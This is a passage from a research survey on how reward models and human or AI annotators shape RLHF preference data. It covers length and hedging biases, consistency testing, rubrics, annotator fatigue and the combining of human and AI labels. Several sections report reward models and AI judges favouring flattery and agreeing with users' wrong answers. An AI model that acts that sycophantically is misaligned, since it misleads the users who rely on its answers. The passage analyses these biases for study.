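Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length by pairing a wrong solution to a school maths problem with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct one. Padding raised the average length of the correct solutions from 171 words to 477. A reward model that ignores padding should pick the correct solution equally often in both cases. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions but usually preferred the padded correct one. Several newer models chose the wrong solution more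 often when the correct one was padded, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated to remove the preference for length.

The direction of a length bias can thus change between generations of reward models. It may also depend on the task. One of the Skywork models tested on the maths problems still tended to score longer responses higher on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2 (rank correlation 0.27), although longer responses there may also be better.

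To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. It is reasonable to prefer a direct answer when it is right and a hedged one when it is wrong, but all five models preferred direct answers in both cases. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Movva and colleagues found the same dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF's labels.

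These models, which score one response at a time, were also sensitive to the order of the answer options within the text. Moving the correct option to another position changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model.

The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. Optimisation can amplify this fault in the policy. The Allen Institute model agreed with wrong suggestions 58% of the time and with correct ones 99.6% of the time. These results are consistent with the finding that reward models favoured flattery no more than people did, because the pairs behind that finding mostly concerned opinions, where agreeing is not a factual error.

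Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer particular language models' writing styles. They measured how much more predictable a response was to one language model than to nine others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. The study used ordinary responses rather than edited ones, so these correlations may partly reflect the quality of a model's answers.

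### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues propose a repair that requires no retraining. Write h for the list of numbers from which a reward model's final layer computes the score. The researchers averaged these lists over responses with a feature, such as padding, and over matching responses without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p associated with the feature. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

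h′ = h − s(p · h)p

Here s is the strength of the correction, normally 1. If the score is w · h, the correction lowers the score by s(p · h)(w · p), which is the part of the score that comes from this direction.

The correction reduced the length and uncertainty biases in all five models and the order bias in three. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to held-out maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

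The right strength for the correction varied by model. In a test of whether reward models prefer "confidence: high" only on correct answers, the full correction raised one Skywork model's correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13 because it also removed useful information. The correction could not reduce sycophantic agreement with wrong suggestions without making something else worse, such as reducing agreement with right ones. The researchers conclude that the reward models represent agreement and correctness along overlapping directions.

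### Familiar wording

Annotators may also prefer text that reads like what they have seen before. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on why chatbots tell the same few jokes, calls this typicality bias. It measures how typical a text is by the probability that a pretrained model assigns to it, and writes the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

plus a noise term. A positive α means that, of two equally good responses, the more probable one gets a higher reward. The researchers took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of rated responses, in which both responses had the same rating for correctness. They estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Equal correctness does not make two responses equal in other ways, however. A muddled sentence is both less predictable and less helpful, so some of this preference may be for clear writing.

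Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimised policy gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Among equally good responses, the exponent increases the advantage of those that were already more common. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so a joke that was twice as likely as another becomes about 100 times as likely. But the estimate of α used the log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the matching exponent is 1.06, so the more likely joke stays about twice as likely as the other. The direction of the effect follows from the formula, but the estimates don't establish that the effect is large.

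*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) compared successive checkpoints of two model families as short-story writers and as AI judges. After the models were trained to imitate example answers, their stories became less surprising per token to an unrelated model, by 9% in one family and 25% in the other. The next stage, DPO, did not reduce this surprise further, although it made the stories more predictable to each family's own final model. The judges' preference for predictable stories hardly changed with training, and any increase was probably below 3 points on an average pair, but length and display order affected their judgments more after training. So preference training need not be the main reason that a model's writing becomes predictable.

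Single words give more direct evidence. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used Meta's Llama to link learning from human feedback to the overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward signal for its optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal scored outputs mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew by almost the same proportion in responses written without that personality. OpenAI did not disclose whether the signal came from human comparisons, so the case shows how a reward can spread a verbal habit but does not show that annotators preferred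 it.

### When more length or structure helps

Readers often benefit from a longer or better-organised answer, and a reward model is then right to score it higher. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that a bias towards style is hard to separate from genuine preference when users ask whatever they like.

Counterfactual pairs answer part of this objection. In the structure test, people compared the same answer as a list and as prose, and they preferred the list. For length, they mostly preferred the shorter version, so the reward models' preference for the longer one doesn't reflect what those readers wanted. But the rewriter had instructions only to add length, which tends to produce padding. The result therefore shows that reward models overvalue padding, but not how they treat an answer that is longer because it covers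 an exception or works through an example. A developer who penalised length in general could lose those answers too.

The comparison also assumes that the edit changed only one feature, but in the paper's own examples it seems to have changed more. In one, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words, gaining phrases such as "muscular fortification" and advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day. People who disliked this version may have disliked the jargon, and a reward model that favored it may have responded to the extra information. In another, the precise answer is in prose while the vague one is mostly a bulleted list, so the reward models' strong preference for structure could explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness. The second rewrite does not solve this, because it cancels only the changes that both rewrites share. In addition, the published prompt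 for removing structure is actually an instruction to remove flattery, probably because of a copying error.

Some features are easier to edit in isolation than others. Removing bold doesn't change the words, and adding "I'm not entirely sure" doesn't change the answer itself, but turning a list into prose requires new sentences. Vagueness can't be separated from content, because making a claim less specific removes information. Nik Khah and Bahreini had the same problem when they tried to vary only how predictable a story was. In one of their two model families, the methods that made stories less predictable also made some of them incoherent, leaving too few usable pairs for a clean comparison.

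## How do instructions, interfaces and working conditions change the labels?

An annotator can label the same pair of responses differently depending on the instructions, the interface and how tired they are. Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is partly survey research, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgements. It finds that, by the standards of survey research, developers do too little to establish that their questions measure the intended quality or to define whose views the answers represent. The paper also compares RLHF to content moderation, because developers tell annotators in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour and the labels then help determine what a model will say.

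### What an answer can mean

Converse (1964) found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this finding and later survey research to preference data, with examples from PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100.

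Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange on three occasions. The user wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the scores were 10, 50 and 100. (PRISM shows several models' replies to an opening message together, so a low score might also mean that another greeting was better.)

A constructed preference is one that people form when asked, from whatever seems important at the time. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because the answer could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive.

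Measurement artefacts come from the task rather than from anyone's opinion. In one case the model repeated the user's message, an obvious failure, and the same annotator scored it 47 one time and 1 another. The higher score suggests that the annotator hadn't read the response.

Annotators with firm preferences can also interpret the question differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If a user writes that they have just lost their job, the second annotator might choose a sympathetic reply and the third a list of steps for claiming benefits. Asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would repeat their first answer. Developers would have to interview annotators about how they read the criteria, or test statistically whether groups interpret the question differently.

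Non-attitudes unrelated to the responses add only random noise. Constructed preferences can add systematic bias, because many annotators may respond to the same noticeable feature, such as formatting.

### Testing for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. Each asks for the same judgement under different conditions:

| Test | What changes | What inconsistent answers may indicate |
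|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The occasion | No real preference |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | A preference formed on the spot |
| Order | Which response comes first | Little effort, or a habit of favouring one position |
| Cross-item | The item, but not the value at stake | No settled position on that value |

For the temporal test, the researchers looked for PRISM annotators who had given scores at least 15 points apart to an identical prompt and response from the same model. They found 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset, because the researchers included only inconsistent scores. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could have a stable preference about the content,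 so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes.

The overall rate of inconsistency is uncertain. In the main text, 20% of 683 pairs of similar PRISM items had scores at least 15 points apart. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, the figure is 55% of about 44,000 pairs.

The framing test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

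The average ratings help distinguish a shared effect of wording from individual inconsistency. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the first wording seemed more harmful to the group. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, yet the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, as random noise would. Of these two changes in wording, only the one in the reactor prompts would have pushed a model trained on the average in a particular direction.

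### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what inconsistency does to group judgements. They used a different measure, based on how much a person's ratings vary within a theme such as child harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings)

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1, and they did not split into reliable and unreliable groups.

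Removing the annotators with high ratios flipped the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. The paper also states that this filtering moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. In its analysis, however, 13.2 is the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

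The flips come from simulations that drew five annotators per prompt and counted an average prompt as harmful when most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

A bigger concern is that the ratio counts any variation within a theme as inconsistency. Suppose a privacy theme includes a question about where a chief executive went to college and a request for a pupil's personal records. Someone who rates the first 5 and the second 90 is making a sensible distinction, but gets a higher ratio than someone who rates both 90. This could help explain why people with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65).

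Filtering on this measure could therefore remove a real minority view, held by people who think fewer requests are harmful. It probably wouldn't exclude one obvious demographic group, because age, politics and other characteristics explained little of the variation in the ratio. Filtering on answers to repeated identical items would be fairer, because a person with an unusual but stable view would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators improves a reward model.

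### From ratings to choices

Both datasets contain ratings, though the PluriHarms ratings are of prompts rather than responses. An annotator's ratings can change without changing which response they would choose. For example, an annotator might rate two responses 60 and 50 on one day and 85 and 75 on another. Both ratings have changed by 25 points, but the annotator still prefers the first response.

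The choice is less reliable if the two ratings vary independently. If each has a standard deviation of 20 points around its usual value, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 28. An annotator who usually rates one response 10 points higher would rate the other one higher about 36% of the time. Rating data can show whether the ratings vary independently only if it includes repeated ratings of both responses in a pair.

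Showing annotators the same pair again would directly test their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each annotator's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful annotators. If a person gives the same answer on 80% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

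People can prefer one response and still change their answer when asked again. Someone who chooses response A 75% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. Those choices still carry information about how strongly the person prefers A, so deleting every inconsistent answer would discard some of that information and make the remaining preferences look stronger than they are.

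### Changing the question while the goal stays the same

When annotators compare chatbot responses, nobody knows the reward they have in mind, so it is hard to tell whether a new interface changes their values or only how they express them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by teaching participants the scoring rules of a grid game, then asking them to compare pairs of short paths through it. Within each experiment, the researchers kept the rules fixed and varied how they asked for the comparison.

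People can compare paths by the points collected along the way, which the paper calls partial return, or by how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available, which it calls regret. Winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing, for example, but buying the ticket may have been a poor decision either way. The researchers tried to steer people towards one basis for comparison or the other:

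| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards points collected | Shift towards decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

The displayed numbers influenced people who hadn't been told to use them. An annotation interface that shows a word count might have a similar effect, though this experiment didn't test one.

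Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" made people rely slightly more on points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers designed the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to emphasise expected outcomes, but it significantly shifted choices towards decision quality. Developers therefore need to test a new wording before relying on it.

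Most of the interventions also led to better learned rewards. Teaching people to count points was an exception. It made their choices fit the assumed model better but produced a worse reward, apparently because several rewards could explain those choices. Some of the other results could reflect differences between participants rather than the interventions, since the statistical tests compared individual labels and each group had only nine or ten people.

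These were sequential decisions rather than text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language-model training compares single responses, where the differences between these ways of judging largely disappear. They could matter more for long tasks. Depending on the question asked, an annotator comparing two coding agents might favor the one that happened to succeed or the one that made better decisions.

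People can also label differently when they know what the labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who believed they were shaping a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted.

### Ratings and choices on the same responses

Developers can ask people to score each response or to choose between two, and these formats often produce different labels. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) converted ratings on a seven-point scale into preferences and compared them with direct choices. The two disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons, including cases where one format gave a tie and the other a winner.

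In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with each student judging the same responses in both formats. Counted the same way, the labels from the two formats differed 40% of the time, but students favoured opposite responses in only 12% of cases. The other disagreements involved a tie in one format. Each student did each task once, so ordinary changes of mind could account for some of the disagreement.

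Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that direct choices are more reliable than ratings, though their supposed reliability is part of why they are popular. Two students agreed in 59% of direct comparisons and in 54% of comparisons where the researchers inferred preferences from ratings. After correcting for chance, agreement was almost identical (0.40 and 0.38). The formats also made different items difficult, with little overlap between the most disputed ratings and the most disputed choices.

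Whether annotators rate responses individually or choose between two may also affect which features they reward. Bansal and colleagues found that people tended to give higher ratings to denser responses but to favour accuracy when choosing between two. A likely reason is that conflicting facts are easier to notice side by side. A reward model trained on ratings could therefore put more weight on density than one trained on choices, even with the same annotators and responses.

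The format developers use to test the finished model also matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on choices and another on ratings, and used each to select the best of several responses. When people judged the results by making choices, the choice-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the improvements were 4 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one. Testing only with choices would have made the choice-trained model look far better.

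### Forced choices, strength and written reasons

Annotators may have no preference between two responses. The student annotators in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study chose "no preference" 20% of the time. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA didn't offer an "equally good" option, because it wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Annotators could rate one response as slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid.

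Forcing annotators to choose revealed differences that ratings had missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. In the other cases, the forced choices usually cancelled out. NVIDIA discarded the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero, along with the 10% of tasks on which annotators differed most. A forced choice can therefore turn a tie into disagreement that a developer later discards, although ties can be useful training data.

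NVIDIA's filtering raised a chance-corrected measure of agreement from 0.489 to 0.878. Part of this increase is automatic, because NVIDIA kept only the three most similar judgements for each task and then dropped disputed tasks. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

NVIDIA used the strength of each preference in two ways. With m equal to 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and d for the preferred response's score minus the other's, the losses are

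margin loss: −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss: −m log σ(d)

The margin loss pushes for a larger score gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss instead makes a "much better" label count three times as much as a "slightly better" one. NVIDIA compared reward models trained on these and other formats, all built on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| What the reward model learned from | Score on RewardBench |
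|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with the margin loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, with the scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices with the scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Written reasons followed by the choice | 88.1 |
| The choice alone, as generated text | 90.0 |

NVIDIA got better results when it weighted labels by the strength of annotators' preferences, and the best results when it used ratings and choices together, but the differences were only a point or two on one benchmark. Weighting by strength could also give obvious formatting differences more influence than subtle errors if annotators feel most strongly about whatever is easiest to see.

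The last two models generated their verdicts as text. Adding the written reasons lowered the score by 1.9 points, even though reasons contain more information than a bare choice. People may struggle to explain a judgement, or may justify it after the fact, so a model that learns to imitate their explanations may not learn to judge better. Reasons are still useful for auditing because they can show that annotators understood the question differently.

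### When experts decide what counts

Developers often let experts decide what makes an answer good and expect the reward model to learn their criteria. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined the result of this approach for answers to scientific questions. It used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, judged by 102 researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, judged by 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise.

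They estimated how a response's chance of winning changed when its lead on a feature grew by one standard deviation, after controlling for length, content and other features:

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citations spread across more sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

In both datasets, experts favoured answers that drew on more varied sources but had fewer citations overall. In ResearchQA, they also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. These results are correlations, so experts may have disliked something other than the number of citations, such as how hard it was to read answers crowded with them.

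Hou and colleagues warn that many annotation projects don't specify how to judge citations, and that even experts can rely on rough impressions. A model might then learn to cite a few varied sources without learning whether they support its claims. Hou and colleagues recommend written rubrics for citations and tools that show annotators the relevant passage, but their study doesn't test either remedy.

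### What written criteria can fix

A written rubric can specify which meaning of a word annotators should use. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, defines helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3 and tells annotators to ignore safety when using it. An annotator who dislikes a harmful but complete answer then knows to record that objection in a different rating.

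Written criteria can introduce a spurious feature. The same rubric assigns a score of 0 to responses "lacking depth and detailed content", which could lead an annotator to mark down a short answer that fully solves the problem. The labels would then favor length because of the instructions. Developers should check both the instructions and the labels for such features.

Guidelines don't guarantee close agreement. NVIDIA gave its annotators written guidelines and examples, while Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately told their student annotators only to judge "quality". Before filtering, agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was 0.489 among NVIDIA's annotators and 0.43 among the students. The projects used different people, responses and scales, so the small gap doesn't measure the effect of guidelines, but it gives no reason to assume that guidelines remove most disagreement.

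Asking annotators for several ratings instead of one can make their judgements easier to understand without improving the reward model. NVIDIA's annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. A developer could still use the separate ratings to check whether annotators confused verbosity with helpfulness.

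An instruction may also have little effect on an AI judge. Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges, three of which showed a significant preference for longer answers on ResearchQA. When they added a sentence telling the judges not to favour length, each judge kept at least 97% of its original choices. Comparing the labels from before and after a new instruction shows whether it changed them.

### Tired and distressed annotators

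Working conditions can affect labels even when the instructions stay the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress or exposure to distressing material could shift what annotators prefer. For example, a strained annotator might become more drawn to replies that offer immediate emotional reassurance. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not measure the effect.

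They write the score as r(x, y | s), where s is the annotator's state, and average the resulting preferences over the states in the dataset:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = average over s of σ(r(x, y₁ | s) − r(x, y₂ | s))

Suppose rested annotators choose a reassuring reply over an equally good plain reply 50% of the time, while strained annotators choose it 70% of the time. If strained annotators provide 30% of the labels, the reassuring reply wins 56% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. Collecting more labels in the same way would not remove the gap because the bias is systematic.

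Shared conditions also make agreement less informative. If 50 annotators work the same difficult shift and the correlation between any two annotators' errors is 0.1, their average is about as precise as that of eight or nine independent annotators. A developer who treated them as 50 separate opinions would be far too confident in that average.

Direct evidence for this hypothesis is limited. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less about people who rank chatbot responses. Workers may move between these jobs and carry strain from one to the other, but that is also part of the hypothesis.

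In a study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, participants learned either to calculate regret or to count points before moving to a new game. Those who learned to calculate regret reported more difficulty focusing, and their choices didn't shift as intended. The researchers suspect that the harder training tired them, but they didn't vary fatigue separately, so the difficulty of the calculation alone could explain the result.

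The proposed audit would look for a distinctive style of emotional validation in publicly available models and measure how early and strongly it appears in a response. Finding that style wouldn't show that strained annotators caused it, because guidelines, users' tastes or the pretraining data could also produce it. Records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks would be more informative, but public datasets usually lack them. A developer could test the effect of fatigue directly by randomly assigning the same pairs to the beginning or end of annotators' shifts and comparing the choices.

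## Who should judge, and what happens when judges disagree?

How a developer should handle a split vote depends on why it asked people to judge. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact (whether a drug dose is correct) or about what a community thinks (whether a joke is offensive). Or they may have authority, meaning their choice counts because of who they are, even if the designer disagrees. Coyne compares annotators in this third role to a small legislature.

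| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | What to do with a 70–30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgement | People who tend to agree with the designer | Compare them with the designer's own labels | Treat the 30 as errors |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | See whether annotators agree with each other | Usually take the majority's answer |
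| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Don't expect agreement | Record the split |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Don't expect agreement | Use a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. When choosing annotators, they counted agreement with their own judgments below 75% against a candidate. Anthropic's researchers let the HH-RLHF annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not screen them for agreement. Coyne reads this approach as a request for evidence, but points out that the researchers discussed hard cases with annotators on Slack, which would have mixed in the researchers' own views.

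Mixing roles can mislead the public as well as spoil the data. If a company says its model reflects the public's values but drops annotators who disagree with its staff, it is still applying its own judgement while appearing to share the responsibility.

How a developer combines annotators' votes changes what the reward model learns. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer one response to another, keeping every vote preserves the split, while keeping only the majority's choice makes the preference look unanimous. Dropping the minority's votes makes sense if those 30 annotators made mistakes, but not if they represent the views of 30% of the public.

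Majority voting suits questions of fact when judges are usually right and make independent mistakes. If five experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time. If a misleading cue leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further.

Coyne recommends collecting data separately for each quality. The developer could settle matters of style, experts could check drug doses, and a sample of the community could judge offensiveness. A representative panel could decide how a chatbot handles political controversy, such as whether it should say who won the 2020 US election. One difficulty is that the panel could vote for the chatbot to withhold a true answer. Developers would also have to weight and combine the separate scores, and Coyne accepts that choosing the weights raises the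 same question of who should decide.

### Crowd workers, experts, users and AI judges

Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs from about $1 to more than $10, while a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Specialists can cost far more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, offered experts $250 an hour and had three of them judge each example. If each judgement took ten minutes, the judgements for one example would cost $125.

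Crowd workers are cheaper than experts, and their combined votes can come close to an expert's judgment. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited online labelled hate speech on TikTok, and an expert then labelled 120 of the same items without seeing their answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with each other (0.65 against 0.47, after correcting for chance). We would expect this if the workers' errors were mostly independent and cancelled out in the vote.

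Individual crowd workers did less well in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compared 165 of them with AI models and three human coders on text-labelling tasks. The AI models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, but the crowd workers agreed with the coders less. Neither study involved comparing chatbot responses, which may be harder. When students compared responses for *RMB* (2024), a reward model benchmark, they agreed with each other 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

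AI judges often agree with each other, but that is weak evidence that they are right. Dsouza and Kovatchev had their students and language models label the same HH-RLHF pairs. The models tended to agree with each other more than the students did, but their labels correlated only moderately with the students' choices, and their ratings of how much better the preferred response was matched the students' ratings poorly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) attributes the gap between the number of judges and the number of effective votes to correlated errors. Under the usual formula for averaging correlated judgements, a correlation of 0.44 between judges' errors would reduce nine votes to about two.

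Ordinary users have an advantage over all of these judges, because they know what they wanted from the answer. Lambert describes chatbot applications that show some users two responses and ask which they prefer, though developers might use these votes only to evaluate models. The two responses can be so alike that the choice is mostly noise. Users also choose whether to vote, may lack the knowledge to check an answer, and may favour answers that agree with what they wrote. The votes on LMArena showed that users can prefer an unsafe answer to a correct refusal.

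AI judges differ in their biases. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three AI models checked the same 28,402 responses for inappropriate agreement with the user. The strictest flagged 42.1% and the most lenient 30.6%, although all three found that preferred responses were more agreeable on average. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several. Hou and colleagues warn that a judge's overall accuracy can hide such biases, so developers should also check for the ones that matter in their application.

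### What a reward model inherits from an AI judge

A reward model trained on AI labels learns to predict the AI judge's choices, including the biased ones. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery far more than people did. If a judge chooses the flattering answer 80% of the time, its labels imply a score gap of 1.39 between the flattering answer and the alternative. People split roughly evenly, which implies almost no gap.

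An AI judge's consistency can also make a slight preference look overwhelming. Suppose 60% of people prefer the warmer of two equally good answers. Their labels imply a score gap of 0.41. An AI judge with the same taste might choose the warmer answer every time, and its labels would then set no upper limit on the gap.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The rule understates how many biases people share, such as a dislike of uncertainty, but it is still a useful warning that consistent AI labels can contain systematic errors.

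AI judges may also favour text written by AI. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), Llama judges preferred machine-written summaries, especially their own, to human ones. Fine-tuning on human data reduced both preferences. After fine-tuning, the smaller judge chose summaries from every source almost exactly half the time, but so would a judge that picked at random. The larger judge still strongly preferred machine-written text.

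Changing the judge won't remove every preference a reward model inherits, because some come from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in reward models' values to their Llama and Gemma base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

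*JudgeProfile* (2026) recommends that developers who train AI judges state which responses are better and also which qualities take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. In Coyne's terms, this would make the AI judge an extension of the designer's judgement. But the judges have to follow the instructions, and in the tests of scientific answers, telling AI judges to ignore length barely changed their choices.

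### Combining human and AI labels

People can correct an AI judge's systematic errors without labelling everything themselves. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people verify a small set of pairs, trained a reward model on AI labels, and tested it on the verified pairs. They then searched for new pairs similar to those the model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. AI judges, given similar human-labelled examples, labelled the new pairs. After eight rounds of this process, the researchers extended the labelling to millions of pairs without further human work.

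In a test of the first round, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it 2.3 points above the starting model's. Giving the AI judges similar human-labelled examples improved on AI filtering alone by 0.9 points, so a small amount of human labelling was more useful when the AI judges had access to it.

However, people did much better with help than without it. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions:

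| What the annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Notes from a language model on what a good answer needed | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling could be chance. In the full procedure, annotators had to look up facts and have an AI model run code, although people made the final decision. Much of the benefit attributed to human judgement therefore seems to have come from giving people ways to check answers.

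Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, reduced human labelling by looking for the AI judge's likely mistakes. GPT-4o labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. If the reward model scored GPT-4o's preferred response only slightly higher than the other, or lower, the label was more likely to be wrong. The researchers sent some of these doubtful pairs to human labellers, trained a new reward model on the corrected labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and repeated the process.

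On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. A policy trained with DPO on the resulting labels beat its starting model in 58.1% of comparisons. The win rate was 55.7% when humans labeled every pair and 49.2% when GPT-4o did all the labeling.

Before running this experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels and flipped the 25% it disagreed with. They treated the corrected labels as the truth and drew the method's "human" annotations from them, so the 89.6% measures agreement with a machine-corrected version of people's choices. Policies trained on the corrected labels won more often than those trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0%), but an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided those wins.

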